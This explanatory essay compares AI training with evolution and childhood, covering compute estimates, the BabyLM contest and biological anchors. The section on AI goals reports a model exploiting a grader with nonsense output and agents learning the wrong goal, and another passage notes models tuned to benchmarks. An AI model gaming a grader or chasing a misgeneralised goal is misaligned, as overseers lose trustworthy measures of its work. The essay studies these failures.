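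Engineers first write code that fixes a model's architecture and learning rule. Pre-training then sets the weights. *Fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training on chosen examples such as conversations, turns a network that continues text into one that answers questions. The model then attempts problems, a program or another model grades its answers, and reinforcement learning makes the successful attempts more likely. Once the model reaches users, its weights normally stay fixed, and it adapts to them only in context.

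| Mapping | Outer loop | Inner loop | What passes between them | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training as "crappy evolution" (Karpathy) | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning and in-context learning | Weights that hold both facts and ways of solving problems | Pre-training copies what people wrote, and its product doesn't have to fit into a small genome |
| Pre-training as childhood | Engineers' design work | Pre-training | Architecture, learning rule and random starting weights | A child hears far fewer words, acts on the world and doesn't stop learning |
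| Pre-training as part of both (Sutskever) | Pre-training, in part | Pre-training, in part | Nothing separate | It uses far more data than a childhood, gives shallower understanding and may lack an equivalent of evolved emotions |
| Code as genome (Byrnes) | None, because engineers do evolution's job | The training run | Source code, including the reward function | An adult goes on learning, while a released model's weights usually don't change |
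| Research community as evolution (Dupoux and colleagues) | Researchers' experiments, papers and shared code | Training runs | Published methods and training recipes | Researchers plan ahead, and they keep intervening while the model learns |

### Pre-training as evolution

Karpathy's reasons for his mapping are mostly practical, as he explained to Patel in *AGI is still a decade away*. He doesn't know how to run evolution, but imitating internet documents works and gives reinforcement learning a starting point. At OpenAI, he worked on an agent without that starting point, which operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys more or less at random and succeeded so rarely that it had almost nothing to learn from. Today's computer-using agents begin as language models, so some of their attempts succeed. An animal that inherits a rough version of a skill has the same advantage.

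When Patel objected that evolution supplies a way of learning rather than knowledge, Karpathy replied that pre-training gives a network both facts and circuits for solving problems and learning in context. He would like to keep those circuits, which he calls the "cognitive core", and remove much of the rest. He guesses that a core of about a billion parameters could hold a very good conversation and look up any facts it lacked.

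His argument is close to Zador's genomic bottleneck. People memorise badly, so they have to look for patterns, while a language model can recite a random string after seeing it once or twice and may rely on memory instead of reasoning. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 GB, some 175 times what the human genome can hold, so pre-training puts much less pressure on a model to find patterns. It's not clear how far memory and reasoning can be separated, though, because a model could hardly reason about a contract if it had forgotten what one is.

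Patel suggested a closer parallel. Gradient descent during pre-training produces a network that can learn in context, much as evolution produced brains that learn by some other process. Wang and colleagues' model of the prefrontal cortex has the same structure. Karpathy doubted that in-context learning is so different from gradient descent. In some experiments, researchers gave a network pairs of numbers that lay on a line, and it could complete a new pair. Its weights appeared to carry out something like gradient descent. But Patel's parallel holds even if both processes use the same learning rule.

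A more serious difference is that pre-training copies examples of intelligent behaviour, while natural selection had none to copy. For this reason, Karpathy says that developers are building "ghosts" rather than animals. A pre-trained model starts its later training with a large share of human culture already in its weights, which newborns do not get from their genes.

### How much a model keeps from each token

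Patel also wondered why models seem more intelligent when they learn in context than their pre-training would suggest. He offered a calculation about Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. The version with 70 billion parameters trained on about 15 trillion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. He gave only the results, but the working is easy to reconstruct. Each parameter takes up 16 bits, so the weights have room for

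$$\frac{70\times10^{9}\times16}{15\times10^{12}}\approx 0.075\ \text{bits per token},$$

which Patel gives as 0.07. While the model reads its current input, it also builds up a *cache*, a set of stored numbers for each token that it can consult when processing later ones. Each of Llama 3's 80 layers stores eight pairs of lists, with 128 numbers in each list and two bytes for each number:

$$80\times8\times2\times128\times2 = 327{,}680\ \text{bytes}= 320\ \text{KB per token}.$$

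That is about 2.6 million bits, or 35 million times what the weights can store per training token. Patel asked whether this difference might explain why learning in context seems so much more capable.

The arithmetic is right, but the size of the cache isn't a measure of what the model has learned. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so telling it which one comes next takes at most $\log_2(128{,}000)\approx17$ bits. The model computes the cache from those tokens and its fixed weights alone, so the cache can't contain more information about the text than the text itself does. This reduces the gap from 35 million to at most

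$$17/0.075\approx230.$$

Real text is also fairly predictable. If a good language model encodes a typical token in two or three bits, the gap is only about 30 or 40.

Most of the 320 KB is therefore the model's own elaboration. The entry for "Paris" may record that Paris is a capital city, which the model learned in pre-training, not from the current page. Engineers also choose how large the cache is. Llama 3 saves memory by having groups of eight components share each pair of lists. If every component had its own pair, as in the standard design, the cache would be eight times larger, but we wouldn't expect the model to learn eight times as much from a sentence.

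The figure for the weights assumes that the model uses every bit of every parameter, but John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that networks of this type can memorise only about 3.6 bits per parameter. On that estimate, the gap would rise again, to between about 120 and 180. The figure is also an average across tokens, and a model might store a rare fact almost completely but keep nothing from a report of rain that resembles many others in its training data.

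The part of Patel's point that remains is more about access to information than its quantity. Karpathy compares knowledge in the weights to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago, and the cache to working memory. A model asked about a book is often roughly right, but it does much better with the relevant chapter in its context. In-context learning is therefore a reasonable counterpart to a person's short-term adaptation, but a poor one to a lifetime of learning, because the cache doesn't change the model lastingly. The cache also takes a lot of memory. At 320 KB per token, a text of 128,000 tokens needs about 42 GB.

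### Pre-training as childhood

In his other interview, Patel asked Sutskever whether pre-training might correspond to the first 13 to 18 years of life, when people mostly learn how the world works. Sutskever saw some similarity to both childhood and evolution, and said pre-training "tries to play the role of both", but he didn't think pre-training had a real human analogue. One reason was the amount of data. A 15-year-old knows much less than a language model, yet understands what they know more deeply and doesn't make the same mistakes.

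Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite studies in which children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. A token is about three-quarters of an English word on average, which gives the following comparison:

| Learner | Words available | Compared with the child |
|---|---|---|
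| Child up to age five | 50 million | 1 |
| Network in a small-data contest, lower limit | 10 million | 0.2 |
| Network in a small-data contest, upper limit | 100 million | 2 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | about 11 trillion | 225,000 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) | about 27 trillion | 540,000 |

The companies with the strongest closed models generally don't publish such figures. These ratios don't show how much text a network needs to learn a language, since a large model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of other languages. To find that out, researchers have to train networks on about as much language as a child gets.

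In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a neural network on part of one child's experience. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, covering about 1% of his waking life. The network learned to match video frames with what adults were saying at that moment. Given a word and four pictures from the same kind of footage, it picked the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With unfamiliar photographs of objects on plain backgrounds, it was right only about 35% of the time. So a network with no built-in concept of an object can learn what some words refer to from a small part of a child's experience. Written transcripts made the task easier, though, because the network didn't have to find the words in a stream of sound.

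#### Networks with child-sized data

The BabyLM Challenge is a contest, first held in 2023, for networks that train on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Its main test of grammar has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is grammatical ("the dogs bark") and the other is nearly identical but ungrammatical ("the dogs barks"). The network is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

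According to Bazin and colleagues, the best networks score 81% when trained on 10 million words and 86% when trained on 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90%, and 20 adults score 96% when their judgements are combined. A network trained on about as many words as a child gets can therefore learn most ordinary grammar without built-in language rules.

The same networks do much worse on the constructions that linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky consider the best evidence for innate grammar. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a child has to move the second "is" rather than the first, because the second belongs to the main clause. Children hear few sentences that would teach them this directly. A network trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of such constructions, where guessing gives 50%. It was hardly better than chance at forming questions,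 and training on 50 million words didn't help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these results neither refute nor confirm the argument for innate grammar. Another kind of network might succeed, and children also have information that text leaves out, such as what the speaker is looking at.

Progress in the contest has been uneven. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report results for 32 networks. With 100 million words of training text, the best entry averaged 58.4 on a set of language tasks, below the 63.0 the organisers got with a winning design from the previous year. With 10 million words, the winner scored 58.3, one point above the organisers' score. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, keep both word limits for the fourth round and add a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

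These networks also get more practice than the limits suggest, because they can go through the same text ten times. A network with 100 million words may therefore process a billion, 20 times as many as a five-year-old has heard. The organisers originally defended unlimited repetition because people can return to their memories of what they have heard. Bazin and colleagues reply that the organisers gave no evidence that children learn grammar this way.

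It is also unclear whether the networks learn the way children do. One study trained networks on 4.3 million words from either conversations with children or Wikipedia, and both groups of networks scored the same for grammar. Ordering texts from simple to complex, as a child might meet them, hasn't reliably helped either. Bazin and colleagues take the equal grammar scores as a sign that networks and children learn differently. The result is suggestive, but another study found an advantage for a corpus made largely of speech, and children in some societies learn to talk although adults rarely speak to them directly.

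Charpentier and colleagues also found that their networks had too little data to learn reliably in context. They cite earlier work in which the circuits needed for this formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 37 times what a child hears by age five. Yet a toddler can learn a new word after hearing it a few times. This supports Karpathy's mapping over the comparison with childhood, because networks seem to need an enormous amount of text to acquire a quick way of learning that children already have. But the figure comes from particular networks that learned only from text, so a better design might need much less.

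### Code as genome, researchers as selection

Byrnes compares the genome to source code, which is written before training begins. His example in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* is the code for training an agent to play Pac-Man. The code specifies how the agent learns and what earns it a reward, but not where the ghosts will be.

Byrnes's mapping doesn't really conflict with Karpathy's, because Byrnes asks who designs the learner and Karpathy asks what a model already has when it starts to practise. A model can get its learning rule from engineers and then get a second, faster way of learning from pre-training. But the two mappings lead to different expectations about what is missing. On Karpathy's, developers might need a better substitute for what evolution provides, with less memory and more reasoning. On Byrnes's, they need a better learning algorithm that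 keeps running after release.

Dupoux and colleagues also compare training to a lifetime, but they think the research community's work corresponds to evolution. Teams vary a design, publish the versions that work and build on each other's code, so the process has variation, selection and inheritance. It resembles cultural evolution more than natural selection, however, because researchers can understand why a method worked, combine ideas from unrelated projects and skip designs that seem hopeless.

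Researchers also do for a language model much of what an animal's brain does for itself. Natural selection shapes an animal but doesn't direct its learning during its life. The animal decides what to look at, when to watch and when to try something, and it notices when it is doing badly. With a language model, engineers choose the data, decide when to switch from prediction to reinforcement learning, and monitor the results. Dupoux and colleagues argue that AI systems therefore don't learn autonomously. In the bilevel formula, the people who choose $\phi$ keep intervening while $\theta$ is changing.

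In AI research, a model's score on public tests partly plays the role that fitness plays in evolution. Sutskever suspects that companies let these tests influence the reinforcement learning tasks they design, often unintentionally. He compares the resulting model to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers by practising for 10,000 hours and memorising every technique. Another student who did well after 100 hours would probably have the better career. Such training might explain why a model can do very well on hard tests but introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, and then bring back the first.

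### Learning mathematics without evolution's help

Sutskever also argues that evolution may not fully explain why people learn from so much less data than models do. He accepts that it may explain this for seeing and moving. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but relies on eyesight that was already good enough in early childhood. Sutskever remembers recognising cars well at five, after seeing little of the world outside his parents' house. Mathematics and programming, however, are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. If people still learn them quickly and reliably, he infers, then people "might have just better machine learning, period". His claim is about learning rather than performance, and he accepted that models already outperform the average person in both subjects.

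One weakness is that a recent skill can use brain systems that evolved earlier, as reading does. In 2009, Véronique Izard and colleagues played newborns sequences of 4 or 12 syllables, and the babies looked longer at pictures with the matching number of objects. Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene reported in 2016 that mathematicians thinking about advanced mathematics used brain areas that also respond to simple numbers and are mostly outside the language areas. So evolution did give people a starting point for mathematics.

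Evolution may not have contributed very much to people's mathematical ability. The Mundurukú people of the Amazon have no words for exact numbers above about five. In 2004, Pierre Pica and colleagues found that Mundurukú speakers could compare large quantities about as well as French speakers but were much worse at exact subtraction. Algebra requires much more than an inherited sense of "more" and "fewer". Programming fits Sutskever's argument better. In 2020, Anna Ivanova and colleagues found that reading code mainly engages brain regions that people use for many kinds of difficult tasks.

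Sutskever's premise that people learn these subjects efficiently also needs qualifying. Children commonly take a year or more to get from reciting the first few numbers to understanding that the last number they count is how many things there are. School mathematics then takes over a decade, with help from teachers and from notation that earlier generations made easier to learn. Programming languages borrow English words and familiar ideas such as lists and files. Some of the efficiency that Sutskever attributes to the learner therefore comes from culture.

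An experiment with video games helps a little to distinguish these possibilities. Video games are as new as programming, yet people learn them far faster than standard learning algorithms do. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues replaced the ladders, keys and enemies in a simple game with meaningless textures but kept the rules the same. People took much longer to finish it, while a learning algorithm with no prior knowledge of such objects did about as well as before on most of the redrawn versions. Much of the players' speed had come from assuming the game would work like the world they knew.

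Sutskever is right that people can't have inherited ready-made solutions for programming, but this doesn't show that they have a better learning algorithm. They might instead have broad expectations about objects, causes and other people's intentions that are useful almost everywhere. Some of these expectations could be innate and others learned in childhood. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need problems where the expectations don't help. The redrawn games suggest that people would lose much of their advantage on such problems.

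### What the mapping implies for an AI's goals

Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but no brain receives a signal that measures how many it will leave. People learn from hunger, pain, pleasure and company, and many use contraception, which reduces the number of descendants they leave. Dupoux and colleagues point out that these substitutes for fitness can lead to addiction or self-harm, and that artificial agents with similar internal signals might have similar problems. If training corresponds to evolution, a model could end up pursuing things that only coincided with success during training.

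If Byrnes is right that training corresponds to a lifetime, engineers write the rewards that the system learns from, and its motives should follow those rewards, including any mistakes in them. Karpathy described a case in which one model graded another's mathematics solutions. The solutions began to trail off into "dhdhdhdh", and because the grader gave these full marks, the model being graded suddenly seemed to have mastered mathematics.

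This makes an AI's goals easier to influence than the example of evolution suggests, but not necessarily easy to predict. People don't simply pursue whatever has rewarded them or would reward them. For example, someone may refuse a drug because they expect to enjoy it too much. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described agents that had been rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. So a learner can acquire the wrong goal from a correct reward, even without an evolutionary stage.

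Language models don't fit either account well, because they are trained on a great deal of text about human motives before they receive any reward. Byrnes's mapping doesn't make him more optimistic. He wrote that he had no idea whether AGI would be easier to make safe if people designed its learning algorithm or an automated search found it.

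## What could take evolution's place in building AI, and at what cost

An automated search for AGI's learning algorithm would have to do on computers some of what natural selection did with animals. Developers could try to rerun evolution in full, run a much shorter version, or have engineers design the algorithm instead. Nobody knows exactly how much computation either rerun would take, but the estimates for the two are so far apart that even rough ones are useful.

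### A million simulated lifetimes

Suppose a human brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations a second, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, it does

$$10^{15}\times10^{9}=10^{24}\ \text{operations}.$$

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) also has a central estimate of $10^{15}$. It cites a range of $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, each passing on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, which makes $10^{13}$ to $2\times10^{15}$ signals a second. No one knows how many operations a computer needs to reproduce one signal, so the total could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

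The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that xAI had used $5\times10^{26}$ operations to train its language model Grok 4, or about 500 human lifetimes' worth of computation. Grok 4 can't learn anything lasting after its release, so a lifetime's worth of computation isn't enough by itself to produce a learner like a person.

An outer loop has to run many lifetimes. Running a million, such as 1,000 generations of 1,000 learners, would take $10^{30}$ operations, or 2,000 times as many as training Grok 4 took. At $10^{17}$ operations per dollar, which Cotra considered optimistic for 2020, this would cost $10 trillion. If prices have halved every two and a half years since then, as she assumed, it would now cost about $2 trillion.

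Time is also a problem, because each generation has to finish before the next one starts. Even if simulated lives ran 1,000 times faster than real ones, each would last 12 days, and 1,000 generations would take 32 years.

A million lives may also be far too few. Miconi used half that many to evolve tiny networks that could learn a narrow family of tasks. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor roughly 300,000 generations ago. If each generation had 10,000 breeding adults, that makes 3 billion human and near-human lives. Simulating them all with modern brains would take $3\times10^{33}$ operations. The search would also have to start from a simulated ape, which nobody knows how to build.

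### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra wanted to forecast when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Since nobody knew how much computation this would take, she asked how much it took to "train" the human brain. The answer depends on what counts as training, so she used several estimates, which she called biological anchors.

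Her *lifetime anchor* counts the operations one brain performs from birth to age 32. Epoch AI's 2022 summary of her report gives about $10^{27}$ operations as the starting point and $10^{28}$ as the final median. The brain figure alone is only $10^{24}$, so the starting point presumably allows for machines being much less efficient than brains. One reason for this allowance is that human technology often compares badly with nature's. Another is that a lower figure would have implied that a system on the scale of AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had a good chance of being transformative.

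Her *evolution anchor* counts what every nervous system has done since the first neurons. According to the derivation quoted in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), she assumed that about $10^{21}$ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one did as much computation as a nematode worm. Together they did $10^{25}$ operations a second, so each worm did about $10^4$, or one or two for each of its 7,000 or so synapses. A billion years is about $3\times10^{16}$ seconds, which she rounded down to $10^{16}$. The total is then

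$$10^{21}\times10^{4}\times10^{16}=10^{41}\ \text{operations}.$$

The *genome anchor* is closer to a shortened rerun of evolution. It assumes a system that needs as much processing power as a brain but has only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes. Gradient descent would then search for good values for those parameters much more efficiently than natural selection could.

Cotra put most of her weight on ordinary neural networks of about the brain's processing power. For these she used the formula

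$$C=F\times H\times K P^{\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the training computation, $F$ is the number of operations for each second of experience, and $P$ is the number of parameters. The *horizon* $H$ is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better. $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of such stretches needed, with $K$ and $\alpha$ estimated from existing networks.

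She worked through the case of a small model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. With a horizon of an hour and 3 billion parameters, training would take

$$10^{11}\times3{,}600\times1{,}700\times(3\times10^{9})^{0.8}\approx2\times10^{25}\ \text{operations}.$$

That much compute would have cost about $200 million in 2020, but it is less than a twentieth of what Grok 4 used. If it took a year of experience to see whether the model had improved, the cost would be nearly 9,000 times higher.

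| Estimate | Operations | Multiple of Grok 4 | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime, with no allowance for inefficiency | $10^{24}$ | 0.002 | – |
| Lifetime anchor | $10^{28}$ | 20 | 5% |
| A million lifetimes | $10^{30}$ | 2,000 | – |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | $10^{32}$ | 200,000 | 15% |
| Genome anchor | $10^{33}$ | 2 million | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | $3\times10^{34}$ | 60 million | 30% |
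| Neural network, horizon of days to decades | $10^{37}$ | 20 billion | 20% |
| Evolution anchor | $10^{41}$ | 200 trillion | 10% |

(She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of these were too low.)

Cotra thought long horizons might be necessary because animals' ability to learn seems to have improved through natural selection over whole lifetimes. But she also suggested ways to shorten the horizons. People can reward behaviour they expect to be useful later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into long chains. Companies now use versions of both methods, so they have already replaced some of what a long outer loop would have to do.

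### How the anchors have held up

Cotra's anchors describe what training would take with the algorithms of 2020, and she underestimated how fast those would improve. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that she expected efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but that it tripled each year. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition and acknowledged that she had spent little time on the question. Putting more recent growth rates into a later version of her model moves its date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

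This also counts against the lifetime anchor. If efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about $10^{29}$ operations at 2020 efficiency, ten times the anchor's median. Yet Grok 4 didn't cause anything like a second Industrial Revolution. The anchor was probably too low for systems built this way, although a better learning algorithm might still need no more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime.

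According to the retrospective, keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to the whole method at the time. He expected someone to discover a new approach that would make the calculations irrelevant. So far most progress has come from scaling up and improving the existing approach, but he was right that the forecast of 2050 was probably too late.

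Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with many of the criticisms but still finds the method useful for setting limits. On that reading, $10^{41}$ operations is an upper limit because developers with that much computing power could fall back on rerunning evolution, though this holds only if the rerun would work.

One reason it might not is that Cotra's sum covers nervous systems and leaves out the world they lived in. A simple calculation suggests that a crude world wouldn't cost much by comparison. Spending another $4\times10^{24}$ operations a second on the surroundings would increase the total by less than half, and it would provide

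$$\frac{4\times10^{24}}{5\times10^{14}\ \text{m}^2}=8\times10^{9}$$

operations a second for each square metre of the Earth's surface. A patch ten metres on each side would get a bit less computing power than a games console from 2013. That is enough for simple physics and graphics but nowhere near enough to simulate chemistry. Whether intelligence could evolve in such a world is unknown.

### Evolution may have been lucky

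Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had already estimated how much computation rerunning evolution would take. They estimated that all the animals alive at one time have about $10^{25}$ neurons, and that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations a second. The lower figure looks a thousand times too low. Even their most abstract model of a neuron needs about one operation a second, so running $10^{25}$ of them a billion times faster than real time takes $10^{34}$ operations a second. Over a year this adds up to $3\times10^{41}$ operations, close to Cotra's figure.

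Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers could avoid much of this computation. A lot of natural selection went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. It also often selected against intelligence, because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether avoiding such waste would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of 11 would reduce Cotra's $10^{41}$ to the computation in a million lifetimes.

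Shulman and Bostrom were mainly concerned with a popular argument, made by the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec among others, that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. Evolution might produce human-level intelligence on most planets with life, or it might need so much luck that it succeeds on only one in $10^{1000}$. Everyone who wonders which is true lives on a planet where it succeeded, so its success here doesn't tell us how often it fails elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom call this an *observation selection effect*.

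Suppose we think it equally likely that intelligence evolves on half of all living planets or on one in a billion. If we picked a distant planet at random and found intelligent life there, the first possibility would become 500 million times more likely than the second. Finding intelligent life on our own planet is different, because we were bound to find it in either case, provided the universe is large enough to contain some observers.

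Philosophers disagree about whether our own existence should still count as evidence. Under the *self-indication assumption*, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all possible observers. A universe where intelligence evolves easily has 500 million times as many observers, so this assumption restores the odds of 500 million to one in favor of easy evolution. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were picked at random from actual observers only, and the odds stay even. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people object to the first assumption because it supports easy evolution almost without looking at any evidence.

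Our own ancestors had to become intelligent for us to be here to study the question, but this selection effect doesn't apply to octopuses and crows, which can also solve problems. Their brains evolved along separate paths, which suggests that flexible learning isn't extraordinarily rare once nervous systems exist. But no other lineage has built a technological civilisation. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could be hard to evolve, and that evolution's success should still make us somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

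Luck could enormously increase the computation needed to rerun evolution. If human-level intelligence evolves on one planet in a thousand, a developer should expect to need a thousand runs, raising the total from $10^{41}$ operations to $10^{44}$. If it evolves on one in $10^{1000}$, no computer would ever be powerful enough. Luck matters much less to engineers who don't rerun evolution, because they can study the human brain however improbable it was.

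### An outer loop with a fixed controller

In March 2026, Dupoux and colleagues proposed a shortened form of evolution. The learner they designed has two systems that learn and a third that controls them.

System A learns by observation, for example by predicting the next moment of a video. It can build compact descriptions of the world from large amounts of data, but it can't choose what to observe, and it struggles to distinguish causes from coincidences. System B learns by action. It can test causes and find entirely new solutions, but it needs a huge number of attempts. A's predictions can let B plan instead of acting at random, and B's actions can give A more informative data.

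The controller, System M, monitors a few simple signals, such as prediction errors, low energy or someone's direct gaze, and opens or closes connections between A, B and a store of memories. It never processes sights or movements itself. During sleep, for instance, it would disconnect the senses and muscles while A and B learned from replayed memories. Its role is somewhat like that of Byrnes's steering subsystem.

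M stays fixed throughout life. Dupoux and colleagues admit that this may seem extreme, since people learn new ways of learning at school. They argue that a fixed M could still support learning from a teacher if it responded to pointing and eye contact by directing A and B to what the teacher was showing.

In their version of the bilevel formula, the design $\phi$ sets up all three systems, but experience changes only two:

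$$A_0,B_0,M=\mathrm{Init}(\phi),\qquad A_{i+1},B_{i+1}=\mathrm{Update}(M,A_i,B_i,\mathrm{Env}).$$

The outer loop adjusts $\phi$ according to how well the learner does over its whole life in the environment $\mathrm{Env}$. People would design only the environments and the measure of fitness. An outer loop is attractive because none of the three systems works well until the others do. A needs data from B's actions, B needs A's descriptions, and M needs reliable signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues suggest starting with simple environments and gradually making them more varied, so that the three systems can evolve together.

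Dupoux and colleagues note that for the outer loop, "a whole life cycle is just one data point", so it needs millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points. If the learners were as large as human brains, this would take at least the $10^{30}$ operations calculated above. The simulated environments have to be realistic yet run faster than real time, and including other agents who can teach is especially hard. Existing methods for bilevel optimisation have mostly worked on fairly simple problems. Dupoux and colleagues think that fully autonomous learners with a broad scope are probably decades away. Their forecast is about machines that learn as children do, and other kinds of AGI might arrive sooner.

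The number of lives also limits what such a search can discover. Suppose the outer loop receives only a final score for each life, and each score carries ten bits. A million lives then provide $10^7$ bits, or a little over a megabyte. That could be enough to pick out a short learning program, but it is about 1/600 of what a human genome can hold. A shortened outer loop therefore can't recover a rich inheritance from scores alone, so people would have to supply most of it. Methods that calculate gradients through a whole life get more information from each one, but they are hard to extend to large systems.

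An outer loop could also raise a moral problem. Dupoux and colleagues point out that if an agent learns from signals that work like pain or fear, its moral status is an open question. The loop would create millions of such agents and discard nearly all of them.

### Searching for the environments as well

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, wanted to automate even more. An *AI-generating algorithm* would search for the learner's architecture, its learning algorithm and the environments it learns in. Clune expected learned components to outperform hand-designed ones in the rest of machine learning, as they had in computer vision. Researchers there spent decades designing detectors for edges and textures by hand, but from about 2012, networks that learned their own features did better.

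He called the alternative the manual approach. Researchers would have to discover perhaps hundreds of components of intelligence and then combine them, which he thought might take a dedicated team on the scale of the Apollo programme. He expected this approach to produce more useful systems in the near to medium term. He thought automated search was more likely to reach general AI first, though he was very uncertain about this.

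Clune also gives a reason to doubt the hand-designed measure of fitness that Dupoux and colleagues would use. Selecting bacteria by their scores on an IQ test would achieve nothing, because they would all score zero. A score can also favor the wrong candidates. The microwave oven came from radar research, and an inventor who kept only the devices that heated food a little faster would probably never have found it. Gradually harder environments would help when every candidate scores zero, but not necessarily when the score is misleading.

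Clune proposes instead that the search generate its own challenges. He and his colleagues had begun this work with an algorithm called POET, which generates new obstacle courses alongside the simulated walkers that learn to cross them. But the part of the search that generates environments also needs a score, and Clune says how to choose one is an open question.

Language models have since weakened Clune's case against the manual approach. Engineers got very far with a few components, mainly one architecture, gradient descent and reinforcement learning, and they used human writing instead of evolved environments. But most of what these models can do came from training rather than hand-written code, as his historical account would lead us to expect.

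### The case for human design

Byrnes reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He argues that it makes sense for people to design the learning algorithm and then let it find complicated rules, such as those for recognising a truck. He accepts that automated search is the best way to build an image classifier, because the rules are so complicated and a computer can test a finished classifier thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm, by contrast, rests on a few general principles, such as that things near each other in space or time tend to be related, and a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks.

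He also doubts that anyone would wait for the search to finish. An early AGI algorithm might need months to build an understanding of the world from scratch. A team would look at what had gone wrong and fix it themselves rather than sit through run after run while an outer loop made one small change at a time. With runs that long, the outer loop might get only dozens of bits of information, enough to adjust a few settings of an algorithm that people had written.

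An algorithm found by search might also run very slowly. If a learner needs to sort a list, a programmer can write code that suits the chip. A search over neural networks might also find a way to sort, but it would have to build it out of matrix multiplications, and Byrnes thinks the result could be slower by orders of magnitude. This slowdown would last for as long as the learner ran. The argument is strongest if AGI needs many different kinds of calculation, as Byrnes believes. If the learner mostly needs operations that neural networks already do efficiently, the slowdown may be small.

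Cotra doubted that researchers would soon write an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do. AlphaStar needed 400,000 years of simulated play to master a game that professionals learn in a few years, and gradient descent had been in use for decades without becoming dramatically better at learning from limited data. She expected researchers to use a simple algorithm to train a network that contains a better learning algorithm. Byrnes objects that this means solving the hardest problem of AGI twice, once in the code and again inside the network.

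He also wrote in his 2021 essay that automated search had not discovered any of the learning algorithms people had heard of. That is no longer true, because Oh and colleagues used search to find Disco57, a rule that beat human-designed rules on Atari games. Disco57 also doesn't fit his picture of an outer loop that adjusts a few understandable settings, because the search set the weights of a whole neural network.

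Byrnes's reasons have held up better than his claim. People designed the structure in which Disco57's search took place, and the agents only had to learn video games, so the outer loop could get plenty of information with a reasonable amount of computation. Nobody has done the same with learners that spend months building a general understanding of the world, which is the case Byrnes was arguing about. For now, the evidence favours a mixture, in which people design the overall system and use search for the parts they can test quickly.

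### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems may increasingly take over the engineers' role. An AI system doing this work would serve as the outer loop, but unlike natural selection, it could read the code, study the records of a failed run and work out what to change. It might therefore learn much more from each run than a single score provides. The runs would still cost money, so it would need small experiments that predict the results of large ones.

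In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this moved the model's median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

AI companies' own figures suggest that AI's role in AI research is growing quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. The same month, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving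 AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Neither company's figure separates routine engineering from finding a better way to learn, and an independent test suggests the difference matters. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The test covered only two cases, and companies have released stronger models since.

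Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many tests, has risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024. If automated research were already speeding up the outer loop a lot, the index should be rising faster than before. But most of the increase that Anthropic reports is only a few months old, so it may not have affected released models yet.

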